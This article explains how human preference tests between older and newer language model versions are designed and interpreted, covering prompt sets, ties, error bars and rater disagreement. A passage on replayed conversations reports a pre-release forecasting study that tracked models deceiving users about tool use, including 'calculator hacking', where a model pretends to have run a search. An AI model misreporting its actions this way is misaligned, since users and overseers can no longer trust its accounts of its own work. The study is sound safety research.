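# Human preference comparisons of instruction following between successive language model versions

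## What is compared when a new model version is tested against an old one

In a human preference comparison of language model versions, people read two answers to the same request, one from an older version of a developer's model, such as GPT-3.5, and one from a newer version, such as GPT-4, and pick the better answer. The share of comparisons that the newer version wins is its preference rate, which developers cite as evidence that it follows instructions better. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites a preference rate of 70.2% over GPT-3.5 to support its statement that GPT-4 is substantially better at following "user intent".

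An invented example shows what goes into such a number. A landlord mentions to a chatbot that a plumber is coming on Thursday from nine to noon, then types, "Write a notice telling my tenants the water will be off. Under 50 words, and don't apologise." The older version writes 31 words without an apology, but leaves out the day and hours. The newer version writes a friendly notice that gives the day and hours and suggests filling a kettle beforehand, but it is 64 words long. Someone who has never met the landlord then sees both notices side by side and must choose between them.

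The prompt is the landlord's request together with the earlier remark about the plumber. The person choosing is the rater, who may be a paid labeler, a volunteer or a user of the product. The comparison is blind when the rater does not know which version wrote which notice. OpenAI withheld the models' names from its GPT-4 labelers and showed the two answers in random order, in case labelers tended to favor the first one. A rater who knows one model's style may still guess which answer it wrote. Many studies allow a tie, while others force a choice.

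The rater sees one response from each version. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so on a second try the newer version might have stopped at 49 words. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of which version is better, and OpenAI's figure is based on 5,214 prompts.

### Snapshots and aliases

A comparison needs two specific models, and a product name does not always identify one. A snapshot is a dated version that the developer says will not change. The *GPT-4* page in OpenAI's developer documentation lists two snapshots, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, which customers can lock in so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". The shorter name gpt-4 is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a different snapshot without changing the name.

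Developers sometimes point an existing model name to a newer snapshot. According to OpenAI documentation copied into a 2023 post on the company's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, the name gpt-3.5-turbo then pointed to the June 13 snapshot, and OpenAI planned to point it to a newer one, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, from December 11. If the switch went ahead on schedule, a researcher who collected answers from gpt-3.5-turbo before and after that date was testing two models under one name.

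A reader cannot tell a snapshot from an alias by checking the name for a date. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* as of September 2025, aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Anthropic has since changed its naming. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 and later undated names are fixed snapshots. Even a fixed snapshot occasionally shows minor differences in behavior, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) constant but may update the software around them, such as the safety classifiers and the logic that samples each word.

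People who use a chatbot through its app are even further from using a fixed version. In August 2026, the catalog in OpenAI's *Models* listed Chat Latest and described it as the "Latest Instant model used in ChatGPT". A study that names only "ChatGPT" identifies the product, and perhaps the month, but not the model version.

### Constraints, intention and liking

Instruction following means doing what the user asks, which includes meeting the stated constraints and fulfilling the evident intention behind the request. The constraints and the intention can conflict, and a rater may also like an answer for reasons that have little to do with either.

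Constraints are the easiest to define. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) adopts a definition in which an instruction has constraints c₁, c₂, …, cₘ, such as a length limit, a required keyword or a format. A verification function V(y, c) equals 1 if the response y satisfies the constraint c, and 0 if it does not. The response must score 1 on every constraint. The landlord set two constraints, and the older notice satisfies both. The newer notice leaves out the apology as required but does not meet the length constraint, so it fails under this definition even if the tenants find it useful.

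A user's intention includes requirements the user didn't state. A landlord who asks for a notice about a water shut-off wants it to give the time, even if they don't ask for it, because the notice would be nearly useless without it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, distinguishes explicit intentions, such as having instructions followed, from implicit ones, such as getting a truthful and harmless answer.

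*Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out Anthropic's aims for its Claude models, has since separated a user's immediate desires from final goals and from background standards the user may not think to mention. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants to hear about the others, and wants the code to stay in the same programming language. Askell and Carlsmith do not count "naive instruction-following" or "pleasing the user" as helpfulness. OpenAI similarly referred to the "letter and spirit" of instructions when it explained its own rules for model behavior in March 2026. Under those rules, a model should follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict.

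Raters often have to guess the spirit of a request, though. If the landlord planned to send the notice through a messaging system that cuts off long texts, a 64-word notice would defeat the purpose as much as one that left out the time, but the rater can't know that. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They also acknowledged that labelers who saw only the prompt might infer an intention the user never had.

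Overall liking covers everything else that makes one answer more agreeable, such as its warmth, its layout or an unrequested suggestion about kettles. Some of these qualities serve the user's intention and others reflect the rater's taste. A vote for the newer model's notice does not show how much each contributed.

Researchers can score each of the three separately. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers graded the overall quality of an output from 1 to 7, and answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether it attempted the wrong task and whether it met a constraint such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." For *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three professional linguists rated 200 responses blind on separate five-point scales for constraints, helpfulness and overall quality.

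The extra effort is worthwhile because an answer can succeed by one measure and fail by another. *MultiVerse* (2026) is a benchmark in which models use software tools to carry out delegated tasks. On its instruction-following tasks, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the resulting state and the final response, and failed only because they broke an instruction. Some instructions concerned procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. A rater who saw only the finished work would have had no reason to penalize those violations.

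### The wording of the question

In a side-by-side vote, the question raters are asked strongly affects which of these qualities counts. OpenAI instructed its GPT-4 labelers to judge whether a response was "what the user would have wanted". Labelers are supposed to set aside their own taste and judge what the landlord intended, so the 50-word limit matters only as far as the landlord would mind the extra 14 words. Many labelers would choose the newer notice on that basis, but the same people would have to choose the older one if they were asked which notice kept to the stated limits.

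Other studies use broader criteria. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, asks raters to choose the "better" response and suggests they consider helpfulness, accuracy and their own "aesthetics", for example when comparing poems. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) picked the answer they "would prefer to receive", which is closer to pure liking.

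Detailed guidelines do not necessarily remove the ambiguity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments, told raters to mark one answer "much better" if it followed all the instructions and the other did not, and to use the same mark for major differences in readability and formatting. Under these guidelines, different raters comparing the landlord's two notices could justify marking either the older or the newer version "much better".

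The criteria behind a preference can change even within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Experiments on wording suggest that these differences affect results, although there is little direct evidence. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, showed people a conversation between two humans beside one between a human and a weak chatbot, and varied the question. Agreement among judges was 69.6% when they were asked which speaker was more boring, and rose to 86.7% when they were asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and to name the interesting one. Each question received about 20 judgments, all on one hand-picked pair of conversations, so the gap amounts to three or four people.

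Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran a more careful test using a simple game instead of a chatbot. Subjects compared routes that a vehicle took to a goal, collecting coins on the way. One route might earn more points while the other reflected better decisions given its starting point. Changing only the question shifted people's choices toward one of these standards, though the effect was significant only in some settings.

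There is also a limit to what any question can reveal about people's preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often read identical questions differently and make up a preference on the spot. They are mainly concerned with judgments about values, where the problem should be worse than with a plumbing notice. But ordinary choices can also be inconsistent. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated their judgments three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

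Human preferences are also used to train the models. Ouyang and colleagues describe a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which labelers first write example answers for a model to imitate. They then rank the model's own answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their preferences. Finally, the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process for Meta's chat models, in which annotators chose between two outputs. A preference test therefore resembles the training target, and Ouyang and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same source as their training prompts, though from different customers. A newer version may win because training taught it to do what people ask, or because it picked up habits that raters happen to like. The second effect can be small. *Word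 Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 52.4% of people's choices went to texts rich in words that preference training had probably promoted, and 47.6% to texts with fewer of them. Training can also draw on more than human choices. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also has Claude critique and revise its own answers against written principles.

### The kinds of study

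Studies of model versions differ most in who writes the prompt and who judges the answers. In laboratory tests with paid raters, these are usually different people, as they were for GPT-4. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a typical routine. Annotators see one prompt and two completions in shuffled order, score each completion from 1 to 5, and may label common faults. They then choose one of five verdicts, which range from "much better" for one completion, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. The developer controls the prompts, the instructions and the choice of raters, which makes the test orderly but also means that no one taking part wanted the answer for their own use.

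On Arena, a public voting site, people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so no one has to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. According to Arena's *How It Works*, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, choose the one that "best fits your needs", and learn the models' names after voting. This method doesn't establish who the voters are or how closely they read. Arena also shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models, which makes the test less independent of training.

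When researchers recruit participants, they know who is comparing the models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), participants from chosen demographic groups picked their own topic, held one conversation with two anonymized models side by side, and then chose a winner or declared a tie on each of five dimensions.

People who use a product for their own purposes provide a different kind of evidence. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, point out that crowdworkers and experts may not be a system's intended audience, and that after deployment developers can measure how long people talk to it and whether they return. These users have real needs, but they usually see one answer at a time, and they may return for reasons unrelated to whether the model followed their instructions.

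Direct checks record which instructions each version followed, without asking which response people prefer. A program counts the words in each notice, or a judge goes through the instructions one at a time. For the landlord's request, the older version would do better on such a check. The check would not detect that the older version's notice never mentions Thursday unless the day was on the list of things to check.

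## How prompt sets are drawn from real use

A developer with a deployed model receives far more requests than raters could read, and it usually filters them before choosing a test set. This filtering could remove the landlord's request at several points. Ouyang and colleagues describe the steps for InstructGPT in some detail.

### From a customer's request to a test prompt

A model developer first needs prompts that it has permission to use. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI displayed a pop-up notice that it could use their prompts to train later models. The team left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground. The prompts are therefore real, but many probably came from developers who were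 experimenting rather than from the eventual users of their products.

When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model, it had no earlier version to collect prompts from, and customers of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote their prompts as instructions. OpenAI therefore asked its labelers to write instruction prompts, basing some of them on the uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Most later prompts came from customers' requests to the resulting model, which OpenAI released in early 2021.

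A simple random sample of these requests would have been repetitive, since a customer who is testing a template may send it hundreds of times with one word changed. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, and kept at most 200 from any one user. The paper's appendix applies the limit to organizations instead, which would be stricter for a company with several accounts. These steps make the sample more varied but less like the actual traffic, because a request that a thousand people send in the same words counts about once.

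The team kept training and test customers separate because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other, and randomly splitting the prompts would have put near-copies of training prompts into the test set. The final test set had 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer, which implies roughly 1,770 customers.

Personal details were a concern mainly for training, because a model can memorize them. Ouyang and colleagues removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information. They kept sensitive requests, which made up 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, and screened labelers for the ability to recognize them.

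Finally, contractors labeled the prompts by task. In the reward model's data, 45.6% were requests to generate text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were requests for ideas and 8.4% were chat. The rest were rewriting, summarizing, classifying and a few smaller uses. The contractors also found that only 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint, not counting constraints about safety, so requests like the landlord's were in the minority. If the test prompts were similar, most of the votes for InstructGPT depended on how well its answers fit what people wanted, and relatively few on whether they kept to a stated limit.

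OpenAI described the test set for GPT-4 much more briefly, in a footnote. It collected prompts from ChatGPT and the API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model. It removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, including personal information, sexual content and hate speech. It also removed short prompts, such as "Hello, ChatGPT!", and "overly-common" ones, which left 5,214 prompts for the test. OpenAI did not report how many prompts it removed, or how many of the rest came from each source or involved each type of task.

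### What people ask for in each source

Researchers outside the companies have built public collections of conversations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, taken from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors used 25 models for free between April and August 2023 and consented through the site's terms of use. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but deliberately kept unsafe ones, which made up about 5% of the total.

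Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics and reported that most concerned coding and software. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) sorted a larger part of the same collection into 150 topics and found that only 21% of conversations were about coding. It counted about 53,000 coding conversations, 132,000 knowledge questions, 9,000 roleplay conversations and 61,000 others. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Zheng and colleagues counted follow-up messages and dropped very short prompts, while the later analysis used only the first message. The later analysis also filed machine learning and math under knowledge, and the measured share of coding depends heavily on how such categories are drawn.

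For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample of 1,000, a classifier labeled 61.9% of the English conversations as assistance or creative writing and 6.7% as coding. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found "deeply personal self-disclosures" in the data.

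A few groups of enthusiasts can also noticeably affect the mix of topics in a collection. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, reports a distinct cluster of conversations in WildChat about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and concluded that WildChat over-represents heavy, skilled users. By the end of the period they studied, quick factual lookups accounted for 49.2% of Copilot use and 16.6% of WildChat use, while text generation accounted for 11.6% and 55.3% respectively. They also found many WildChat prompts that repeated an identical template, as if a program had sent them. The terms of access probably attracted both heavy users and automated use, since the service was free,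 required no account and, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes, did not have the usage limits of a regular ChatGPT account.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) sorts Arena's prompts into 600 clusters on subjects such as poetry, coding, math and medicine, the largest of which makes up only 1% of the total. The clusters show variety but are too small to show how much of the traffic is coding overall. A later release, described in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), is more useful for that because it tags each prompt for features such as code or math. It contains 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

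HUMAINE, the project behind *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, samples people instead of requests. Its researchers recruited 23,404 participants through Prolific, a site for paid research, and balanced them across 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants choose their own topics, so the researchers control who takes part but not the mix of tasks. People who have to think of a topic for a paid study may also ask for different things than people who need help with a real problem.

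| Source | Who wrote the prompts | Reported mix of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI customers on the Playground, plus some labelers | Generation 45.6%, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, as grouped in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* | Visitors to a free site with 25 models | Knowledge questions 52%, coding 21%, roleplay 4%, various 24% |
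| Zhao and colleagues | Users of a free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 service | Assistance or creative writing 61.9%, analysis 13.6%, coding 6.7%, facts 6.3%, math 6.1% |
| Bing Copilot, from Hicke and Tomlinson | Users of a mainstream product, late September 2024 | Factual lookup 49.2%, information gathering 19.2%, text generation 11.6% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Visitors who came to compare models | 600 topics, none above about 1% |

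The categories differ between rows, and their shares within a source can change quickly. In WildChat, text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations over the period that Hicke and Tomlinson analyzed.

### How the mix changes the result

An overall preference rate is an average of the rates for each kind of task, weighted by how common each task is in the prompt set. For two tasks,

overall rate = (share of coding × rate on coding) + (share of writing × rate on writing).

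Suppose that a new version wins 65% of comparisons on coding and 42% on writing. If coding makes up 60% of the prompts and writing the other 40%, the overall rate is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 42 = 55.8%, and the developer can report that people prefer the new version. If coding makes up only 20%, the overall rate with the same models and raters is 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 42 = 46.6%, and people prefer the old one. The preferred version changes when coding is about 35% of the prompts.

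The sources above differ enough to affect this result. Among WildChat prompts that are either coding or in the category that includes creative writing, about a tenth are coding. With that mix, the invented new version would win only 44% of comparisons.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing a separate rate for each task, so that readers can weight the rates to suit their own use. A software company would care mostly about the 65%, and a landlord about the 42%. This works only if the prompts in each category resemble the reader's own. Rates for rare tasks are also based on few comparisons. Classification, for example, made up 3.5% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues labeled for their reward model. At the same share, their test set would have contained only about 110 classification prompts.

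### What the filters remove

Filtering by topic can distort a comparison if the old and new versions differ more on some kinds of request than on others, and there is some evidence that they do. In WildChat's first two months, software flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies as toxic than of the users' messages. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's June 27 model update. Most of the flagged user messages were sexual, and OpenAI removed sexual content from its GPT-4 test. The filter therefore excluded a kind of request on which a model update apparently made a large difference.

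It is hard to know which version benefits from filtering out requests that a model might refuse. Some raters would penalize a newer model for refusing a request that the older model fulfilled, while others would reward it. A preference rate from filtered prompts reflects neither reaction.

Removing greetings and other trivial prompts probably has a more predictable effect. Two versions are likely to answer "Hello" in much the same way, so these comparisons would mostly be ties or arbitrary choices. Without them, the winner's margin should look larger than it would across all traffic. Some researchers go further and select difficult prompts. Zheng and colleagues extracted 200 of the most challenging prompts from their collection because such prompts show the difference between stronger and weaker models more clearly. This is sensible for ranking models, but it overstates how often an ordinary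 user would notice the difference.

Technical and contractual limits keep other requests out of prompt sets. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. The sample included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and it excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from the API and the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. A preference test on the same sample would miss a lot of professional work, including every request to edit an attached document.

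### Prompts written for an older model

People learn what a model can do and write their requests accordingly. A developer testing a new version before release has only prompts that people wrote for earlier versions. GPT-4's test prompts were presumably written for earlier models too, since OpenAI published the result when it released GPT-4.

Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from people using an early InstructGPT model, which could put the older GPT-3 at a disadvantage. GPT-3 users often wrote the start of a text for the model to continue. One example in the paper, based on real prompts, is a list of baby names that stops after "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." The team therefore ran a second comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The main InstructGPT models did slightly worse at the larger sizes, but the results did not change significantly. Prompt style alone therefore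 did not explain InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3.

The most direct measurement of how people adapt their prompts to a model comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked participants to reproduce a target image as closely as possible. They analyzed 1,893 people, who each made at least ten attempts with a randomly assigned model without knowing which one it was. People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches and wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average than people using the older DALL-E 2.

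The researchers then ran the prompts from each group through both models. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average similarity between the generated images and the target. The total gain from the upgrade splits into two parts:

- the model effect, Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts) = 0.0084
- the prompting effect, Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts) = 0.0079

Only about half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from the model itself. The rest appeared when people wrote their prompts while using DALL-E 3. Those prompts contained detail that only the newer model could use, since they gave no significant advantage on DALL-E 2.

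If the same were true of language models, a test on old prompts would miss about half of the benefit users eventually get from a new version. The study is weak evidence for this, because it covered only one pair of image models and scored similarity by computer rather than asking people which image they preferred. Participants also had immediate feedback and a chance at an $8 bonus, which gave them unusually good reasons to experiment.

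Ordinary users seem to adapt much less. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months and found that their habits barely changed. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%, while the rise across all users was about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. The study did not isolate the effect of a model upgrade, so it can't show how people respond to one. It suggests that old prompts may represent existing users fairly well for some time, even as newcomers change the overall mix.

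### Replayed conversations

Many requests make sense only as part of a conversation. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange. To test a new version on such requests, a developer can cut off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new version write the next reply.

The earlier replies in that conversation still come from the old version. Suppose the landlord's first notice had come back at 90 words and the landlord had replied, "Too long, I said under 50." A new version that would have kept to the limit now has to respond to a complaint about the old version's mistake. The replay tests how well the new version fixes the notice, but not whether it would have avoided the mistake. Replays may also include an unusually high number of the old version's failures, since dissatisfied users often have to write again.

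Williams and colleagues measured how much the recorded context affects misbehavior, rather than preference. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the earlier GPT-5.2's deployment and then from its own. An AI grader checked both sets of replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Differences between the two sets of conversations would have put the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at worst. That figure includes the effects of both the old model's replies and any change in what users were asking.

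The larger errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. A preference test could have the same problem if raters judged replies the new version wrote without its usual tools.

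The error in a preference rate cannot be inferred from a factor of 2.5 in the rate of a rare fault. A developer could measure that error after release by having both versions answer conversations from each deployment and asking raters to compare the replies. If the new version did much better on conversations from its own deployment than on those from the old version's, the replay had underestimated it.

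Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than sampling from a longer history. They found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though they caution that OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those periods.

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead, with some loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance. The conversations were two to three years old by then and had taken place with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

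Replay is hardest when the model acts as an agent, such as when it searches files and runs programs over hundreds of steps. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the tool results recorded during the old model's run. This is safe and uses few resources, but there is no recorded result if the new model opens a file that the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent plausible results, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past tool calls. They then showed an AI judge a real run and a simulated one. When the simulating model had all of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it had none of them, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

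## How a preference rate is calculated and what it means

If there were no ties, GPT-4's 70.2% preference rate on 5,214 prompts means about 3,660 wins. Ties complicate the calculation.

### Ties

Suppose raters compare two versions on 100 prompts, and the newer version wins 45, ties 35 and loses 20. The preference rate depends on how the developer treats the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Preference rate |
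|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Count each tie as half a win | (45 + 17.5) / 100 | 62.5% |
| Leave ties out | 45 / (45 + 20) | 69.2% |

The version won more than twice as often as it lost, but the 45% can make it look as if it lost more often than it won. Counting a tie as half a win is common. Arena has done this, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* does too. OpenAI did not report whether GPT-4's labelers could choose a tie or how it would have counted one.

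Under the half-win rule, more ties bring the rate closer to 50%. If t is the share of ties and d is the newer version's share of the remaining votes,

preference rate = t/2 + (1 − t) × d.

Participants in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* chose a tie in 10% of comparisons when picking an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. If each tie counts as half a win, a version that won 69.2% of the decided votes would score 67.3% with 10% ties and 56.7% with 65% ties.

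Ties also depend heavily on the prompts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of Arena votes, 30–40% of which were ties. GPT-4.1 graded 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but barely more likely between models with similar ratings. A test set full of easy questions can therefore make a real improvement look small. Ratings that ignored ties also predicted later votes, including ties, slightly better than ratings that counted them.

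### What 70% preferred means

A preference rate is a probability. A 70% rate means that if a developer picks a prompt at random from the test set, generates one answer with each version and shows both to one of its raters, the rater has a 70% chance of choosing the newer version's answer.

A preference rate measures how often raters choose the new version's answer, not how much better that answer is. A new version could reach 70% by being slightly better on every prompt, so that seven in ten raters choose it each time. It could also reach 70% by being clearly better on 40% of prompts, where every rater chooses it, and no different on the rest, where raters who have to choose would split evenly (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%). Many users would hardly notice the first improvement, but the second would matter a lot to people whose requests fall in the 40%.

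The other 30% of its answers may still have been good, since the rater has to pick one answer even when both are good. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, participants named an overall winner about 90% of the time, yet an AI judge rated 92.6% of the conversations as achieving their purpose. Most of the losing models were therefore probably adequate. Both answers can also be bad. If both of the landlord's notices had run past 50 words, one of them would still have won, and the vote would have counted toward the preference rate. Arena offers voters a "both are bad" button, but a simple preference rate doesn't show how often they press it.

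### Sampling error

A developer tests a sample of prompts but usually wants to know about all the requests like them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to calculate the uncertainty. For a share p of n independent yes-or-no results, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For GPT-4, SE = √(0.702 × 0.298 / 5,214) = 0.0063, which gives an interval of about 69.0% to 71.4%. If OpenAI repeated the test many times with new prompts from the same source, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate for that source.

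Smaller tests are much less precise. Ouyang and colleagues' test set would have contained roughly 110 classification requests, and a 60% rate on that many prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 69%. A developer needs about 2,400 comparisons to distinguish a 52% rate from an even split.

When a tie counts as half a win, each result is 0, ½ or 1, so the formula needs a small change. Miller recommends using the measured spread of the results, and points out that the yes-or-no formula gives intervals that are too wide in such cases. With the 45 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses above, that formula overstates the standard error by about a quarter.

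A more serious problem is that judgments are rarely independent. One customer may contribute several similar prompts, and one rater may judge hundreds of answers with the same fondness for bullet points. Ten votes from that rater contain less information than one vote from each of ten people. Miller corrects for this by grouping related results into clusters and adding a term for how closely the results in each cluster move together:

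SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where s̄ is the average result and the sum runs over all pairs of different results i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If results in a cluster are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger.

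As an invented example of how this could affect the GPT-4 result, suppose 50 labelers each judged about 104 prompts, and the correlation between two judgments by the same labeler was only 0.02. The standard error would be about 1.75 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 68.0% to 72.4%. GPT-4's lead would still be clear, but a 52% result with a simple interval of about 51% to 53% would no longer be distinguishable from an even split.

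Random variation in the models' answers adds to the uncertainty. Averaging results over several answers to each prompt reduces this part of it, but not the part that comes from using only a sample of the possible prompts. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, generating two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

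Developers often leave out intervals. OpenAI gave none for its 70.2%, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them, describes reporting results without error bars as still the usual practice. Even a correct interval applies only to the kind of prompts and raters in the test. A different mix of tasks could change the rate much more than sampling error would.

### Rater error and disagreement

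Some votes are mistakes. A rater may misread the request, miss a false statement or click the wrong button. Suppose that careful raters would prefer the newer version in 80% of comparisons, but a fifth of judgments flip at random. The developer then records

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

or 68%. The first product is the share of true wins that raters recorded correctly, and the second is the share of true losses that they recorded as wins. For any error rate e below one half,

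observed rate = 50% + (1 − 2e) × (true rate − 50%).

Random errors therefore make the difference between two versions look smaller, but don't change which one is ahead. Collecting more votes doesn't correct this, because the interval narrows around 68%. Guessing shrinks the difference less than flipping does, since a guess is right half the time. If a fifth of raters guessed, the observed rate would be 74%.

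Researchers usually can't observe the error rate directly, so they measure how often raters agree:

- Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.
- In *HREF*, which tested instruction following specifically, average agreement was 67.0%, and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.
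- In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

If every comparison had one right answer, and two raters each made independent errors at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% would then mean an error rate of about 16%, and correcting for those errors would raise a reported preference rate of 70.2% to about 80%. This correction isn't justified for GPT-4, because its labelers may have agreed more or less often than Ouyang and colleagues' did. It also assumes that every comparison has a right answer, and many don't. In *Chatbot Arena*, two experts judging the same pairs of answers disagreed in 10–20% of cases, mostly because the prompt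 had no single correct response.

The same check suggests how much careless voting matters. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up factual claims. On 160 pairs of answers from GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Arena's users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76.3% of the time, and the experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. Random errors in some of the users' votes would explain this difference, although the experts may also have cared more about accuracy.

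Errors are especially likely when the important difference is hard to see. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Raters may split evenly in both cases. For example, few people would count the words in the landlord's two notices, so a vote could come out near 50–50 even if every rater would choose the shorter one after counting. In Xing's model, the strength of a preference in the votes is the real difference multiplied by the attention raters give it. When attention is low, halving it means a study needs about four times as many votes to detect the same difference. A near-even result between two versions is therefore weak evidence that they follow instructions equally well.

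### Converting votes into scores

A preference rate describes one pair of models. Arena compares dozens, and many pairs receive few votes or none, so it combines all the votes into one score per model. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a positive strength π and assumes that

P(new beats old) = π(new) / (π(new) + π(old)).

A version with twice the strength of its predecessor should therefore win two votes in three. Writing each strength as e^s, where s is the model's score, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π(new) gives

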